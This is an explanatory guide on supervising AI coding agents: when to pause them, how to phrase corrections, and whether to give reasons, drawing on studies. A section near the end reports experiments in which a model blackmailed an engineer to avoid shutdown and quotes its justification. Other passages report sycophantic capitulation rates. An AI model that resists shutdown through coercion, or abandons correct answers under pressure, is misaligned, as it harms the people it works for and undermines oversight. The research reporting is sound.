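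An alternative is to wait for signs of trouble. LivePlan, built by Liu and colleagues, uses fixed rules to detect ten such signs, including repeating an action, editing before finding the fault, and submitting work without testing it. One rule triggers when the agent spends seven consecutive steps on the same phase of the job, such as searching for the fault. The researchers chose seven because the longest such stretch averaged 5.6 steps in successful runs and 7.6 in failed ones. The system gives advice, often from a stronger model, only when a rule triggers.

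Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with the five-step adviser, using three agents on difficult Python tasks. The totals below cover all three agents and count only runs in which each system gave advice.

| Change from the agent working alone | Five-step adviser | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that became successes | 99 | 92 |
| Successes that became failures | 44 | 11 |

The two systems rescued about the same number of tasks, but LivePlan spoiled far fewer. It also stepped in less often, though it still gave advice at least once in 83% to 94% of runs. In all 244 rescued runs across the study, it first gave advice in the first third of the trajectory. That fits the idea that early help works, but Liu and colleagues did not test giving the same advice later.

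Warning signs miss agents that go wrong in an orderly way. When Wang and colleagues tested LivePlan for the Cadence study, the agent failed 152 tasks, and in 35 of those no rule triggered. In those cases, the agent had changed the wrong code, written faulty logic or repaired only part of the problem. The submission-date error in the expense-report job would be just as hard to detect.

### Stopping at the first edit

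*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) uses a decision by the agent as the signal to step in. The system stops the agent when it first tries to change the program's source code. By then the agent has usually investigated the problem but has not yet built anything on its conclusions.

The researchers chose this point after examining 500 recorded bug-fixing runs by an agent using Qwen3-Coder. In the 476 runs that contained such an edit, the median position was 60% of the way through the run. Before the edit, the agent mostly ran commands and read files.

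If aₜ is the action that the agent proposes at step t, and Π is the list of source files that existed before the run, PAUSE stops at step

k* = min{t : aₜ is a request to edit a file in Π}

The harness needs only the type of action and the file name to recognise this moment, so no model has to judge the timing. A live run then goes as follows:

1. The agent reads files, runs commands and writes temporary test scripts without interruption.
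2. When it first asks to edit a source file, the harness blocks the request.
3. A second model, the *planner*, receives the task and the record of the investigation. It doesn't see the blocked edit or the agent's reasons for it, and it can't open files itself.
4. The planner writes one plan that gives the likely cause, the code to change and the reason for the repair.
5. The harness adds the plan to the agent's context, and the agent continues with everything it had already read and written.
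6. The agent chooses its next action. It may propose the same edit again or do something else, and PAUSE doesn't intervene again.

Patel and colleagues tested this on 500 Python tasks (SWE-bench Verified) and 300 tasks in nine programming languages (SWE-bench Multilingual). Qwen3-Coder did the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol advised it. The costs below are totals for the whole set of tasks and include only the advice.

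| Method | Python tasks solved | Cost of advice | Multilingual tasks solved | Cost of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50.2% | $0 | 28.3% | $0 |
| LivePlan | 61.8% | $26 | 39.3% | $16 |
| SICA's overseer | 67.6% | $232 | 44.3% | $160 |
| PAUSE | 65.0% | $26 | 43.0% | $24 |

The gains from PAUSE in the paper's abstract are percentage points, although they are written with a per cent sign. On the Python tasks, the share solved rose 14.8 points, from 50.2% to 65.0%. The agent solved 74 more tasks, an increase of about 29%.

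All three kinds of help clearly beat no help, but the differences between PAUSE and the other two could be due to chance. The difference in cost between PAUSE and the overseer is much clearer. SICA's overseer made about 20 reviews per Python task, while PAUSE made at most one plan, at 11% of the cost. The overseer also nearly doubled the amount of text the agent itself processed, whereas PAUSE slightly reduced it.

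PAUSE also disrupted few successful runs. In OpenHands, a different harness, the agent solved 227 of the 500 Python tasks without PAUSE. With PAUSE, it solved 106 of the 273 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 22 that it had previously solved. In the previous section's terms, r is 0.39 and d is 0.10, so this intervention would be worthwhile for an agent that fails more than about 20% of its tasks. These rates include some tasks whose results would have changed on a second run even without PAUSE.

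In a third harness, Pi, the gain was only 6 points, probably in part because the agent sometimes changed source files by running a command instead of using the editing tool, and those changes didn't trigger the pause. A supervisor who relies on this signal should check that her harness detects every way of changing a file.

The pause helps little without a well-informed adviser. In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues restored 223 failed runs to a point shortly before the first edit and let them continue. The agent rescued 9 runs with no plan, 12 with a plan from its own model, and 79 with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol.

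### Would an earlier or later pause work better?

To test the effect of timing, Patel and colleagues resumed the same failed runs from four different points. At each point, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new plan from what the agent had found so far, and every run got the same number of further steps. They could compare all four points on 161 tasks.

| Where the run restarted | Tasks rescued |
|---|---|
| After 20% of the actions | 43 (26.7%) |
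| After the agent's last written reasoning before the first edit | 56 (34.8%) |
| Immediately before the first edit | 50 (31.1%) |
| After 90% of the actions | 50 (31.1%) |

The second row shows the point that PAUSE normally uses for recorded runs. That point did best, but none of the other three was significantly worse, even when the researchers compared each pair on a larger set of tasks. The clearest difference was with the 20% point, where the planner had seen little of the investigation. Even a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in eight. In a smaller test on 29 runs, waiting for a later edit rescued 15 tasks, the same number as stopping at the first edit.

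Patel and colleagues write that their experiments confirm the first edit as a balance between too early and too late, but the results don't support a claim that strong. A live run stops at the edit request itself, so its closest match is the third row, which ties with the 90% point. The test also favored late pauses, because a live agent that is 90% of the way through might not have enough steps left to redo its work. And since all the runs had failed, the comparison can't show which moment is least likely to disrupt a good run.

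The first edit is still a sensible time to step in, for practical reasons. The supervisor doesn't have to guess how long the run will be, the agent has gathered evidence she can use, and there are no source-code changes to undo. If she misses it, the results suggest that a well-informed correction can still work later.

### When to stop the date-filter job

The agent on the expense-report job should need about a dozen steps of reading, so its first edit will probably come around step 13 of 40. That is earlier than the 60% in the PAUSE recordings, which makes sense because an agent adding a filter doesn't have to reproduce a bug first. Each possible signal would lead the supervisor to look at the submission-date error at a different time:

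| Signal | When she looks | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| A check every five steps | Steps 5 and 10 | The agent is still reading, so there is nothing to correct |
| The first edit | Step 13 | The proposed code names the wrong date, and nothing depends on it yet |
| A check every five steps | Step 15 | The same error, after about three edits |
| A warning sign | Probably never | The tests pass and the agent doesn't repeat itself |
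| The finished job | Step 40 | About fifteen edits, some of which the agent has to redo |

The regular check at step 15 would come only two steps after the first edit, so it would work almost as well if she noticed the error. But she would have to look at the work up to eight times, and the earlier section on supervision gives good reason to doubt that she would read carefully every time, whereas one planned stop is easier to take seriously.

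She therefore sets the harness to require her approval before any change to a source file. Unlike the planner in PAUSE, she should read the agent's proposed edit, because the code has to specify a date field even if the plan didn't.

Once the first edit is right, she can let the agent change `filters.py` and `report_list.html` without asking. It still has to ask before changing `reports.py`, which is on her watch list. She also checks on the agent if the same command fails three times, in case it is stuck on something she didn't foresee.

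For the first twelve steps she leaves the agent alone, even when it opens the code for the reminder emails. At step 13 it asks to edit `filters.py`. She had told it to convert old dates with `dates.py` and to use the date on the receipt. The new code converts the dates correctly but then compares them with `submitted_date`, so she declines the edit before it runs.

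## Correcting the agent without derailing it

The supervisor declined the edit at step 13 and now has to get the agent to use the correct date while keeping what it got right, including the date conversion and twelve steps of reading.

### Four ways to deliver a correction

The supervisor can add a message and let the agent continue, or undo its latest steps first (a *rollback*). She can also start a new session with a better brief, or fix the code herself. These methods differ mainly in what they leave in the agent's context.

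| Method | What stays in the context | What she gives up | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a message and continue | Everything, including the wrong steps | Nothing | The error is recent and most of the work is sound |
| Roll back and continue | The steps before the error, plus the correction | All later steps, including useful discoveries | She can tell where the agent went wrong, and it has built on the error |
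| Start afresh with a better brief | Only the new instructions | The agent's whole investigation | The agent misread the task from the start, or several corrections have failed |
| Fix the work herself | Everything, including the old version of the code | Her own time | The fix is quicker to make than to describe |

To roll back an agent's work, the supervisor has to restore both the files and the conversation to an earlier point. If she restores only the files, the agent still reads its wrong steps and may rely on edits that no longer exist. Restoring only the conversation leaves the faulty code in place, and the agent has no record of writing it. She also has to add the correction, because an agent that restarts from the same text may well make the same choice again.

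When a supervisor fixes the code herself, she should tell the agent what she changed. Otherwise the agent may work from the old version in its context and put the error back.

### Why a corrected error still matters

An agent's wrong steps stay in its context after a correction, and it rereads them before every new action. In several experiments, this made further errors more likely.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a deliberately easy task. The context contained a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without reasoning first. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong, and measured how often it did the addition correctly at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors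 rose, an effect the paper calls *self-conditioning*. Larger models handled long records better, but a record full of errors still made them less accurate.

Even a small drop in accuracy matters over a long job. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is then about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 97%, it has an even chance of completing 23, and its chance of finishing a 40-step job without an error falls from 67% to 30%. Real agents repair some of their errors, so these figures are too pessimistic, but they show why a slightly less accurate agent can be much less useful.

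Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. This is reassuring because leading agents now reason before they act. But these models could do each addition without checking how they had done the earlier ones, whereas an agent repairing its own code has to read the faulty version.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that situation. They gave reasoning models fairly hard problems, each with a wrong solution written by another model, and told them to check that solution before writing their own. The table gives average scores on problems from four mathematics competitions.

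| Model | No draft in the context | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro lost only about two points, so the strongest models seem to resist wrong drafts fairly well, at least in mathematics. However, several of Gemini 3 Pro's published scores are identical to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may be a copying error.

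When Cheng and colleagues labelled a draft as incorrect and warned the model against copying it, scores on most tasks still fell substantially. In a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the new solutions were still structured like the rejected one. Telling a smaller model to ignore an earlier attempt is probably a weak instruction.

### When a fresh start is worth it

The best-known evidence for starting again comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). A simulated user gave 15 models the instructions for six types of task, including programming, one detail at a time. Scores averaged 39% lower than when the models received the complete instructions at once. The models tended to guess the missing details, attempt a full answer too early and then rely on it too heavily. The two reasoning models did no better than the others.

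The researchers also tried repeating all the details at the end of the conversation:

| Model | Details spread over several messages | The same, then all details repeated at the end | All details in one message, in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4% | 66.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 76.6% | 90.9% |

The last two columns roughly compare adding a thorough message to the conversation with starting fresh. In both cases the model ends up with every requirement in one message, but in the middle column it also reads its earlier attempts. The fresh start scored 14 to 18 points higher. However, both models are from 2024, and the simulated user only added details and never corrected an error.

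The case for clearing the record looks weaker in tests on newer models. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations of this type with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Blanking at least one reply improved the result in 64% of these conversations, but blanking most replies made no difference. With about six replies per conversation, some of those improvements would have happened by chance, though a check on one model found a benefit beyond that of running the conversation again.

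If a few replies cause most of the harm, rolling back to just before the bad step may work as well as a restart and keep more of the work. But a restart also puts all the requirements in one place, which blanking old replies doesn't do. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop in performance more to a gap between what users mean and what models assume than to a lack of ability. If that is right, a restart helps more by giving the agent a better brief than by clearing its old replies.

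Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and taking the summary to a new conversation. The supervisor should read the summary first, because it may list the agent's guesses among her requirements.

### Why agents fail to take up corrections

Even a clear and accurate correction may not work. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models, which had up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer, which it had been given, sometimes with a full solution.

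Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, even the best models finished 15 to 25% below the level they could have reached by using all the feedback. Claude had received good feedback but failed to use it on 63% to 100% of the questions it still got wrong after ten attempts, depending on the subject. The models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps did not explain these failures. The earlier wrong answers stayed in the context, so contextual drag may be part of the reason.

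Detailed feedback still worked much better than only telling the model it was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 of the 30 AIME problems with detailed feedback, but only 14 when the feedback was "The answer is wrong!" The levelling-off suggests that if two or three specific corrections of the same error have failed, a fourth is unlikely to help, and the supervisor should roll back, restart or fix the work herself.

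The timing of a correction within the agent's reasoning can also cause trouble. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested open-weight models by changing problems while the models were still reasoning about them. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and it fell most when the change came late. In one programming problem, the update said that a jury's scores started at 1 instead of 0. In its reasoning, the model identified the conflict with the original wording and began to question the update.

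A short note saying that the update really came from the user removed the problem on easier mathematics and reduced it on harder tasks. With the note, continuing usually took less total reasoning than starting again. The researchers wrote the note in the model's own voice, inside its reasoning, which most supervisors can't do. But a supervisor can say that her correction replaces an earlier instruction, so the agent doesn't have to work out which to follow. She can also wait for the current step to end, as Claude Code does automatically.

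### When the supervisor is wrong

An agent may also accept a correction that it should have refused. This is a form of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an early test in which ten older models changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?"

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more recent figures, which are lower but still worrying. The same question changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model. When the user insisted on something false, models changed 15% to 34% of their answers, and 13% to 27.5% of judgements went from right to wrong. For the reasoning model o3, that figure was 18%.

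Models give way to a user's claim much more readily when they can't check it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models and found that they almost always stood by easily checked facts, however hard the user pushed. On puzzles, they gave way more often as the user's answer became harder to disprove. In the expense-report job, an agent would probably object if the supervisor claimed that `dates.py` didn't exist, because it can open the file. If she misremembered which date the accounts office uses, the agent couldn't check and would probably do as she said. She therefore needs to be most careful about facts that only she can supply.

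A vague challenge is a poor way to check a suspected error. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but didn't help them repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found, however, that a bare challenge can lead a model to correct itself when it has room to reason before replying. Agents usually have that room, but asking for evidence is still safer: "Which date field does this line compare? Tell me before you change anything."

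### Wink and AgentTether

Two systems show how corrections work over longer jobs. Wink, Meta's system from an earlier section, uses the mildest of the four methods. While the coding agent works, a second model reads its trajectory at regular intervals. If the second model finds a problem, the harness adds a short list of dos and don'ts to the agent's context after the agent's next action. In one case, the agent was reading code by hand although the user had asked for a particular code-review tool. Wink's correction specified the tool and its settings, and the agent followed it.

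The 91% recovery rate mentioned earlier applies to sessions in which Wink stepped in once. The rate was 79% when it stepped in more than once, probably because those jobs were harder. In a separate comparison, Nanda and colleagues withheld corrections from a random share of sessions. Wink detected misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks on those sessions, compared with 15.1% of its checks on sessions where it also corrected the agent. In a sample of failures that the researchers read, the agent had ignored the correction in 37% and stopped work too early in 22%.

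AgentTether (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restarts the job with a better brief and then adds reminders along the way. The researchers tested it on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a bank. An agent using Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of 261 tasks at first, then got up to three more attempts at each failed task under different conditions.

| What the agent received | Tasks repaired |
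|---|---|
| Nothing | 53 (43%) |
| An assessment of the failed result | 48 (39%) |
| Its own reflections on the failure | 55 (45%) |
| A diagnosis with guidance for the next attempt | 74 (60%) |
| The same guidance, plus reminders during the attempt | 85 (69%) |

Telling the agent only how its result had failed worked no better than letting it try again. Diagnosing the cause helped because it usually lay well before the visible failure. In the failed banking tasks that involved a wrong or missing action, the first such error came a median of four required steps before the end. Repeating a task is easier in a simulation, though, because no real money has moved.

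Agents also stop following corrections over time, and the reminders address this. In 173 repeat attempts that began with written guidance, the researchers noted when each agent first broke it. Right after receiving the guidance, 99% of agents were following it, but this fell to 71% by the fifth tool call and below half by the thirteenth. After one violation, an agent counted as not following the guidance for the rest of the attempt, so some of these agents may still have been following part of it.

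AgentTether reminds the agent only when it has evidence that the agent is drifting, and it leaves a gap between reminders. It then uses the least disruptive response that will work, usually a note at the end of a tool's result, which the agent reads before its next action. If the agent is about to stop too early or answer off the point, AgentTether can use a stronger option, a separate message in the user's role. It stops sending reminders once the agent has made all the expected corrections.

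With reminders added to the guidance, the agent completed 13 banking tasks that it had failed with guidance alone, but failed three that it had completed. It received an average of 11 reminders on each newly completed task and 29 on each newly failed one. Three tasks are too few to establish a limit, and difficult tasks may simply trigger more reminders. Still, too many reminders could do harm, because in the logs, repeated warnings about an action the agent needed to take sometimes led it to plan again instead of acting.

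### Checking that the correction worked

An agent that replies "Understood, I'll use the receipt date" has only repeated the correction. The supervisor needs to look at its next relevant action and compare the new code with the old. She should also check that the agent hasn't overcorrected, for example by replacing `submitted_date` throughout the program, which would fix the filter but might break the payroll program.

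One check may not be enough, since agents often drift back later. Based on the AgentTether figures, reasonable points to recheck a correction made at step 13 are around steps 18 and 26, though these are only rough guides because the figures come from customer service, not coding. A test that fails whenever the error returns is better still, because it works even when the supervisor isn't watching.

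### The message for the date filter

Her first draft might be:

> That's not the right date. Are you sure about this? Please fix it and be more careful.

The agent could easily take this as a complaint about the date conversion, the part it got right, and rewrite that instead. "Be more careful" also gives it nothing to act on. A better message would be:

> Filter on `receipt_date`, not `submitted_date`. That is the only thing wrong with your edit to `filters.py`, so keep the conversion with `dates.py`. Don't change `submitted_date` where the program already uses it. Show me the corrected edit before you continue. When you get to the tests, add a report whose two dates fall in different months.

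This correction identifies the error, protects the good work and sets up two checks. It doesn't explain why the accounts office needs the receipt date, which is a separate decision. The agent might object, for example because some old reports have no receipt date. If it does, she should look at those reports before insisting, because the agent will probably give way once she insists.

Adding a message is the right method here because she stopped the edit before it ran, so there is nothing in the files to undo, and a restart would throw away twelve useful steps. If she had found the error at step 40, after about fifteen edits, it would be better to restore the files and the conversation to step 12 and add the same correction there. If the agent got the field wrong again after two clear messages, she could change the one word herself and tell the agent she had done so.

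At step 14 the agent proposes the edit again with `receipt_date` and the same conversion. She reads the changed lines and approves them.

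## Giving the reason for a correction

At step 14 the agent filters by the right date, but nothing in its context explains why that date is right. The supervisor could have added that the accounts office must record each cost in the month the employee spent the money. This would not change the edit she has just approved, but it might affect later ones.

### Explained feedback for people

A teacher can tell a student that an answer is wrong, give the right answer, or explain it. Fabienne van der Kleij and colleagues compared these options in *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students’ learning outcomes* (2015), which combines 40 studies. The table gives average effects on learning, in standard deviations.

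| Feedback | Effect |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.05 |
| The correct answer | 0.32 |
| More detail, such as an explanation | 0.49 |

Telling learners only whether an answer was right or wrong had almost no effect. Most of the improvement came from giving the correct answer, and explaining it added a smaller amount. These are averages of results that varied widely, from −0.78 to 2.29. Explanations had a larger advantage when the learning went beyond simple facts and procedures.

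In *Explanation feedback is better than correct answer feedback for promoting transfer* (Butler, Godbole and Marsh, 2012), people read passages and answered short questions. After each answer, they saw the correct answer, an explanation of it, or no feedback. Two days later, people who had read explanations did no better on the same questions than people who had seen only the correct answers, but they did better on new questions that required them to apply what they had learned.

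John Hattie and Helen Timperley's 2007 review put the average effect of all feedback at 0.79. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, analysed 435 individual studies and found a lower average of 0.48, with about one effect in six negative. Rewards and punishments had an effect of 0.24, corrections 0.46 and "high-information" feedback 0.99. The last figure doesn't isolate the effect of giving a reason, because feedback counted as high-information only if it also helped students monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation.

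Longer feedback can also be worse. *Focus on Formative Feedback*, the journal version of Shute's review (2008), describes an experiment by Kulhavy and colleagues in which students read a 2,400-word passage and answered 16 multiple-choice questions. Some saw only the correct answers, while others also read why their answer was wrong and where in the passage to look. The students with the simplest feedback learned more and spent less time on it. In a 1976 study by Hanna, the strongest students did best when told only whether their answers were right, and the weakest did best with an explanation, which resembles expertise reversal. Shute recommends covering the what, how and why of a problem in pieces small enough for the learner to use.

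A strong student can often work out the reason for a correction without being told, and a strong agent may be able to as well, but only if it can find the information behind the correction.

### What a reason can do for an agent

A correction usually fits several rules. "Filter on `receipt_date`" could mean that only this filter should use the receipt date, that anything sorting costs into months should use it, or that the whole program should. All three rules lead to the same edit at step 14, so the supervisor can't tell from that edit which rule the agent will follow next.

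A reason makes some of the rules more likely than others. Let k be a possible rule, c the correction and w the reason. By Bayes' rule,

p(k | c, w) ∝ p(k | c) · p(w | k, c)

The last factor is the chance that someone with rule k in mind would give this reason. Suppose the supervisor says that accounts has to put each cost in the month of the receipt. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

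| Possible rule | Probability before the reason | Chance of giving this reason | Probability after the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this filter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| Anything that sorts costs into months | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| The whole program | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The rule she meant goes from being the least likely to the most likely. A language model doesn't explicitly do this calculation, but the calculation shows why one sentence can change what the agent does in a case the correction didn't cover.

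*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the effect in much simpler agents, which learned by trial and error to pick the odd one out of several objects. During training, the right object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the reward which feature mattered. In the test, one object differed in colour, another in shape and another in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

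These agents learned from the explanations through training, which worked better than supplying the explanations as input. The experiment therefore shows what a reason can convey, but not how well a language model will use a reason given in its context.

Giving a reason can also help the agent work out where a rule applies. If the supervisor says only "Don't touch `reports.py`", the agent has to treat the whole file as off limits. If she adds that payroll depends on the output of one function, the agent can tell that the rest of the file is safe to edit. When two instructions conflict, knowing the reasons helps the agent decide which to follow, because it can see what would go wrong if it broke either one.

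The table gives a prediction for each use. Nobody has tested these cases, and a strong agent might do the right thing without being told the reason.

| Correction and reason | New situation | Likely result without the reason | Likely result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on `receipt_date`, because accounts puts each cost in the month of the receipt | The supervisor asks for monthly totals | The agent may total costs by submission date, which other parts of the program use | It totals them by receipt date |
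| Don't touch `reports.py`, because payroll breaks if one function's output changes structure | The filter needs a new database query | The agent avoids the file and loads every report, which is slow | It adds a separate function and leaves the payroll one alone |
| Filter on `receipt_date`, for the same reason as above | Some old reports have no receipt date, but the project's instructions say every report must appear under a month | The agent fills the gaps with submission dates | It sees that this could put costs in the wrong month, and asks |

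### Tests of reasons in the context

Early evidence suggested that explanations help. In a 2022 paper, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues added explanations to the solved examples in prompts for 40 difficult tasks. The explanations improved the results of large models but not small ones, and they helped more when the researchers had tuned them on a few test questions.

A later experiment found the opposite. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight mathematics problems, each with a wrong solution and a right one. One version also included an explanation of each mistake, written by GPT-4. The models then solved new problems, corrected faulty solutions and judged whether solutions were right. They did better without the explanations in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. The average advantage was about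 2 percentage points both for solving problems and for correcting solutions.

The models seem to have inferred the reasons without being told them. Human judges rated their explanations of errors in new solutions 0.98 out of 2 when the models had seen only wrong and right solutions, and 1.01 when they had also seen GPT-4's explanations. That makes sense in mathematics, where comparing the two solutions can be enough to find the mistake. For example, one wrong solution divides the calories in a bag of cookies by the number of bags in a box instead of multiplying them, which a model that can do the calculation can spot from the right solution.

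The supervisor's correction also shows the agent a wrong version (`submitted_date`) and a right one (`receipt_date`), but the agent can't work out from the two names what the accounts office does with the list. The experiment is therefore good evidence against explaining what the agent can see for itself, such as why a misspelled file name caused an error, but weak evidence against giving a reason that only the supervisor knows.

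The explainer's knowledge seems to matter. Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback on wrong answers: a statement that the answer was wrong, an analysis by the model that had made the mistake, and an analysis by another model, GPT-4.1 mini. Both analyses drew on the correct answer. The three Llama models in this comparison generally did better with their own analysis than with the bare statement, and better still with GPT-4.1 mini's analysis. On the science questions in GPQA, Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, 10.6 percentage points more than with the bare statement. The analyses also located the error and suggested how to fix it, so the reasons may account for only part of the benefit.

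Vasudev and colleagues report the least encouraging result. Their critic interrupted agents when it predicted failure, normally warning them only that they were likely to fail. In a further test on HotPotQA, they replaced this warning with a short explanation based on the task, the trajectory and the action the critic had flagged.

| What the agent received | Qwen-3-8B | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|
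| No intervention | 57.0% | 64.0% |
| Standard warning | 49.7% | 36.7% |
| Explanation | 54.0% | 24.7% |

The explanation helped Qwen-3-8B somewhat and hurt MiniMax-M2.1 badly, and both did worse than when the critic didn't intervene. For Qwen-3-8B, the explanation was little better than removing the text, which gave 52.0%. A third model, GLM-4.7, scored 71.0% with the standard warning and 68.7% with silence. But the paper's main results give 66.7% for the same model and kind of warning, so gaps of two or three points mean little, though MiniMax-M2.1's 12-point drop is harder to dismiss.

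The agent's own model wrote these explanations, so unlike a human expert's, they contained no facts that the agent couldn't have found itself. The critic also interrupted runs that were going well, and the model was then presumably explaining an error that didn't exist. The test shows that a longer explanation can do harm if it adds no new knowledge. It doesn't show what happens when a supervisor who knows the firm explains a real mistake.

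The comparison closest to an ordinary correction is informal. In the blog post *anthropic almost zeroed out agentic misalignment in claude* (2026), a practitioner describes telling models to turn off coloured output when running commands, with and without the reason that colour codes waste context space. Without the reason, models failed to follow the rule in a few per cent of cases, and with it they failed less often. The post gives no exact figures, so the result is only a reason to run a proper test.

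### Reasons in training

Developers have also tried teaching models the reasons behind rules during training. In December 2024, OpenAI described *deliberative alignment*, which trains reasoning models to recall the company's written safety rules and reason about how they apply before answering. The trained models became harder to trick into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. These results support training models to reason about rules, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from explaining the rules rather than from the models knowing what the rules say.

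Anthropic went further in January 2026 with a new *constitution*, the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving from a simple list of rules towards teaching the model how to think. The constitution gives reasons for most of its guidance. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

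Four months later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments that come closer to comparing reasons with behaviour. The researchers mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in fictional scenarios that gave it a goal and a harmful way to achieve it. In one, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

| Further training | Harmful behaviour in the tests |
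|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it behaved well and was more likely to discuss its values | About 3% |

To produce the third set, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the answers, then removed those instructions before training. The results were similar when they made all the sets the same size.

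This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons, because the answers may have differed in other ways too. The instructions used to produce the best set also told the assistant to be open, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. Still, every answer in both sets avoided the harmful act, so examples of good behaviour alone clearly weren't enough.

A second experiment trained the model on situations unlike the tests, in which a user faced an ethical problem and the assistant gave advice. This reduced harmful behaviour about as much as training on a set of test-like scenarios 28 times the size, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%.

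Training on behaviour in familiar scenarios carried over less well to new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never used blackmail in those tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The two models also differ in other ways, but the result fits Butler and colleagues' finding that explanations made a difference for people only on new questions.

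Most supervisors can't train a model, and a sentence in the context may not work the way thousands of training examples do. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that other developers may get different results with their own models. Still, these experiments suggest that a reason should matter more for cases the supervisor hasn't described than for the one she is correcting.

### When a firm rule works better

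A wrong reason can do more damage than a wrong instruction. Suppose the supervisor correctly told the agent to use the receipt date but gave a false reason, "because submission dates are unreliable". The agent couldn't easily check this reason, so it would probably accept it. It would fix the filter, but it might then wrongly replace the submission date elsewhere, for example in a calculation of how long a claim has been waiting for approval. If the supervisor doesn't know the reason for a rule, she should give the rule alone and say which parts of the program it covers.

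An agent can also find arguments for setting a reason aside. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail in one of their tests. The model called the plan "an ethical gray area" but decided that its main goal, serving American interests, required it to avoid being shut down. In the expense-report job, an agent that knows why it mustn't change the payroll function's output might search the project, find no payroll code, and conclude that the reason no longer applies. But the payroll program is on another machine, so the search wouldn't show that.

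Firm rules are also easier to check. A simple test can check whether the payroll function still returns the same fields, but not whether the agent has understood what the accounts department needs. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that rules make violations easier to identify and the model harder to manipulate.

Firmer wording helps up to a point. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models kept to a constraint in their standing instructions when a user's request conflicted with it. Average compliance was 78.3% with simple wording, 93.2% when the wording explicitly rejected attempts to override the constraint, and 85.0% with the strictest wording. Between the last two wordings, DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. Adding capital letters and threats to a rule may therefore make it less effective.

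*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that compliance dropped in nearly all the models it tested when a prompt contained more than 15 constraints. Giving the agent a reason might make some rules unnecessary. If the agent knows that the accounts department uses the list to assign costs to months, the supervisor may not need separate rules for the filter, the totals and the sort order.

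She doesn't have to choose between the two. For anything that could do serious damage, it makes sense to state a firm rule, give the reason, and rule out the agent acting on its own reading of that reason:

> Don't change what this function returns, even if no code here seems to depend on it. The payroll program calls it from another machine every Friday. If you think it has to change, ask me first.

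The reason allows the agent to add other functions to `reports.py`, and the last sentence makes clear that she decides on any exception. She should still read every edit to that file, as her watch list requires.

### The reason for the date filter

The agent has stopped at step 14 to wait for her approval, so she can add the reason without interrupting it again:

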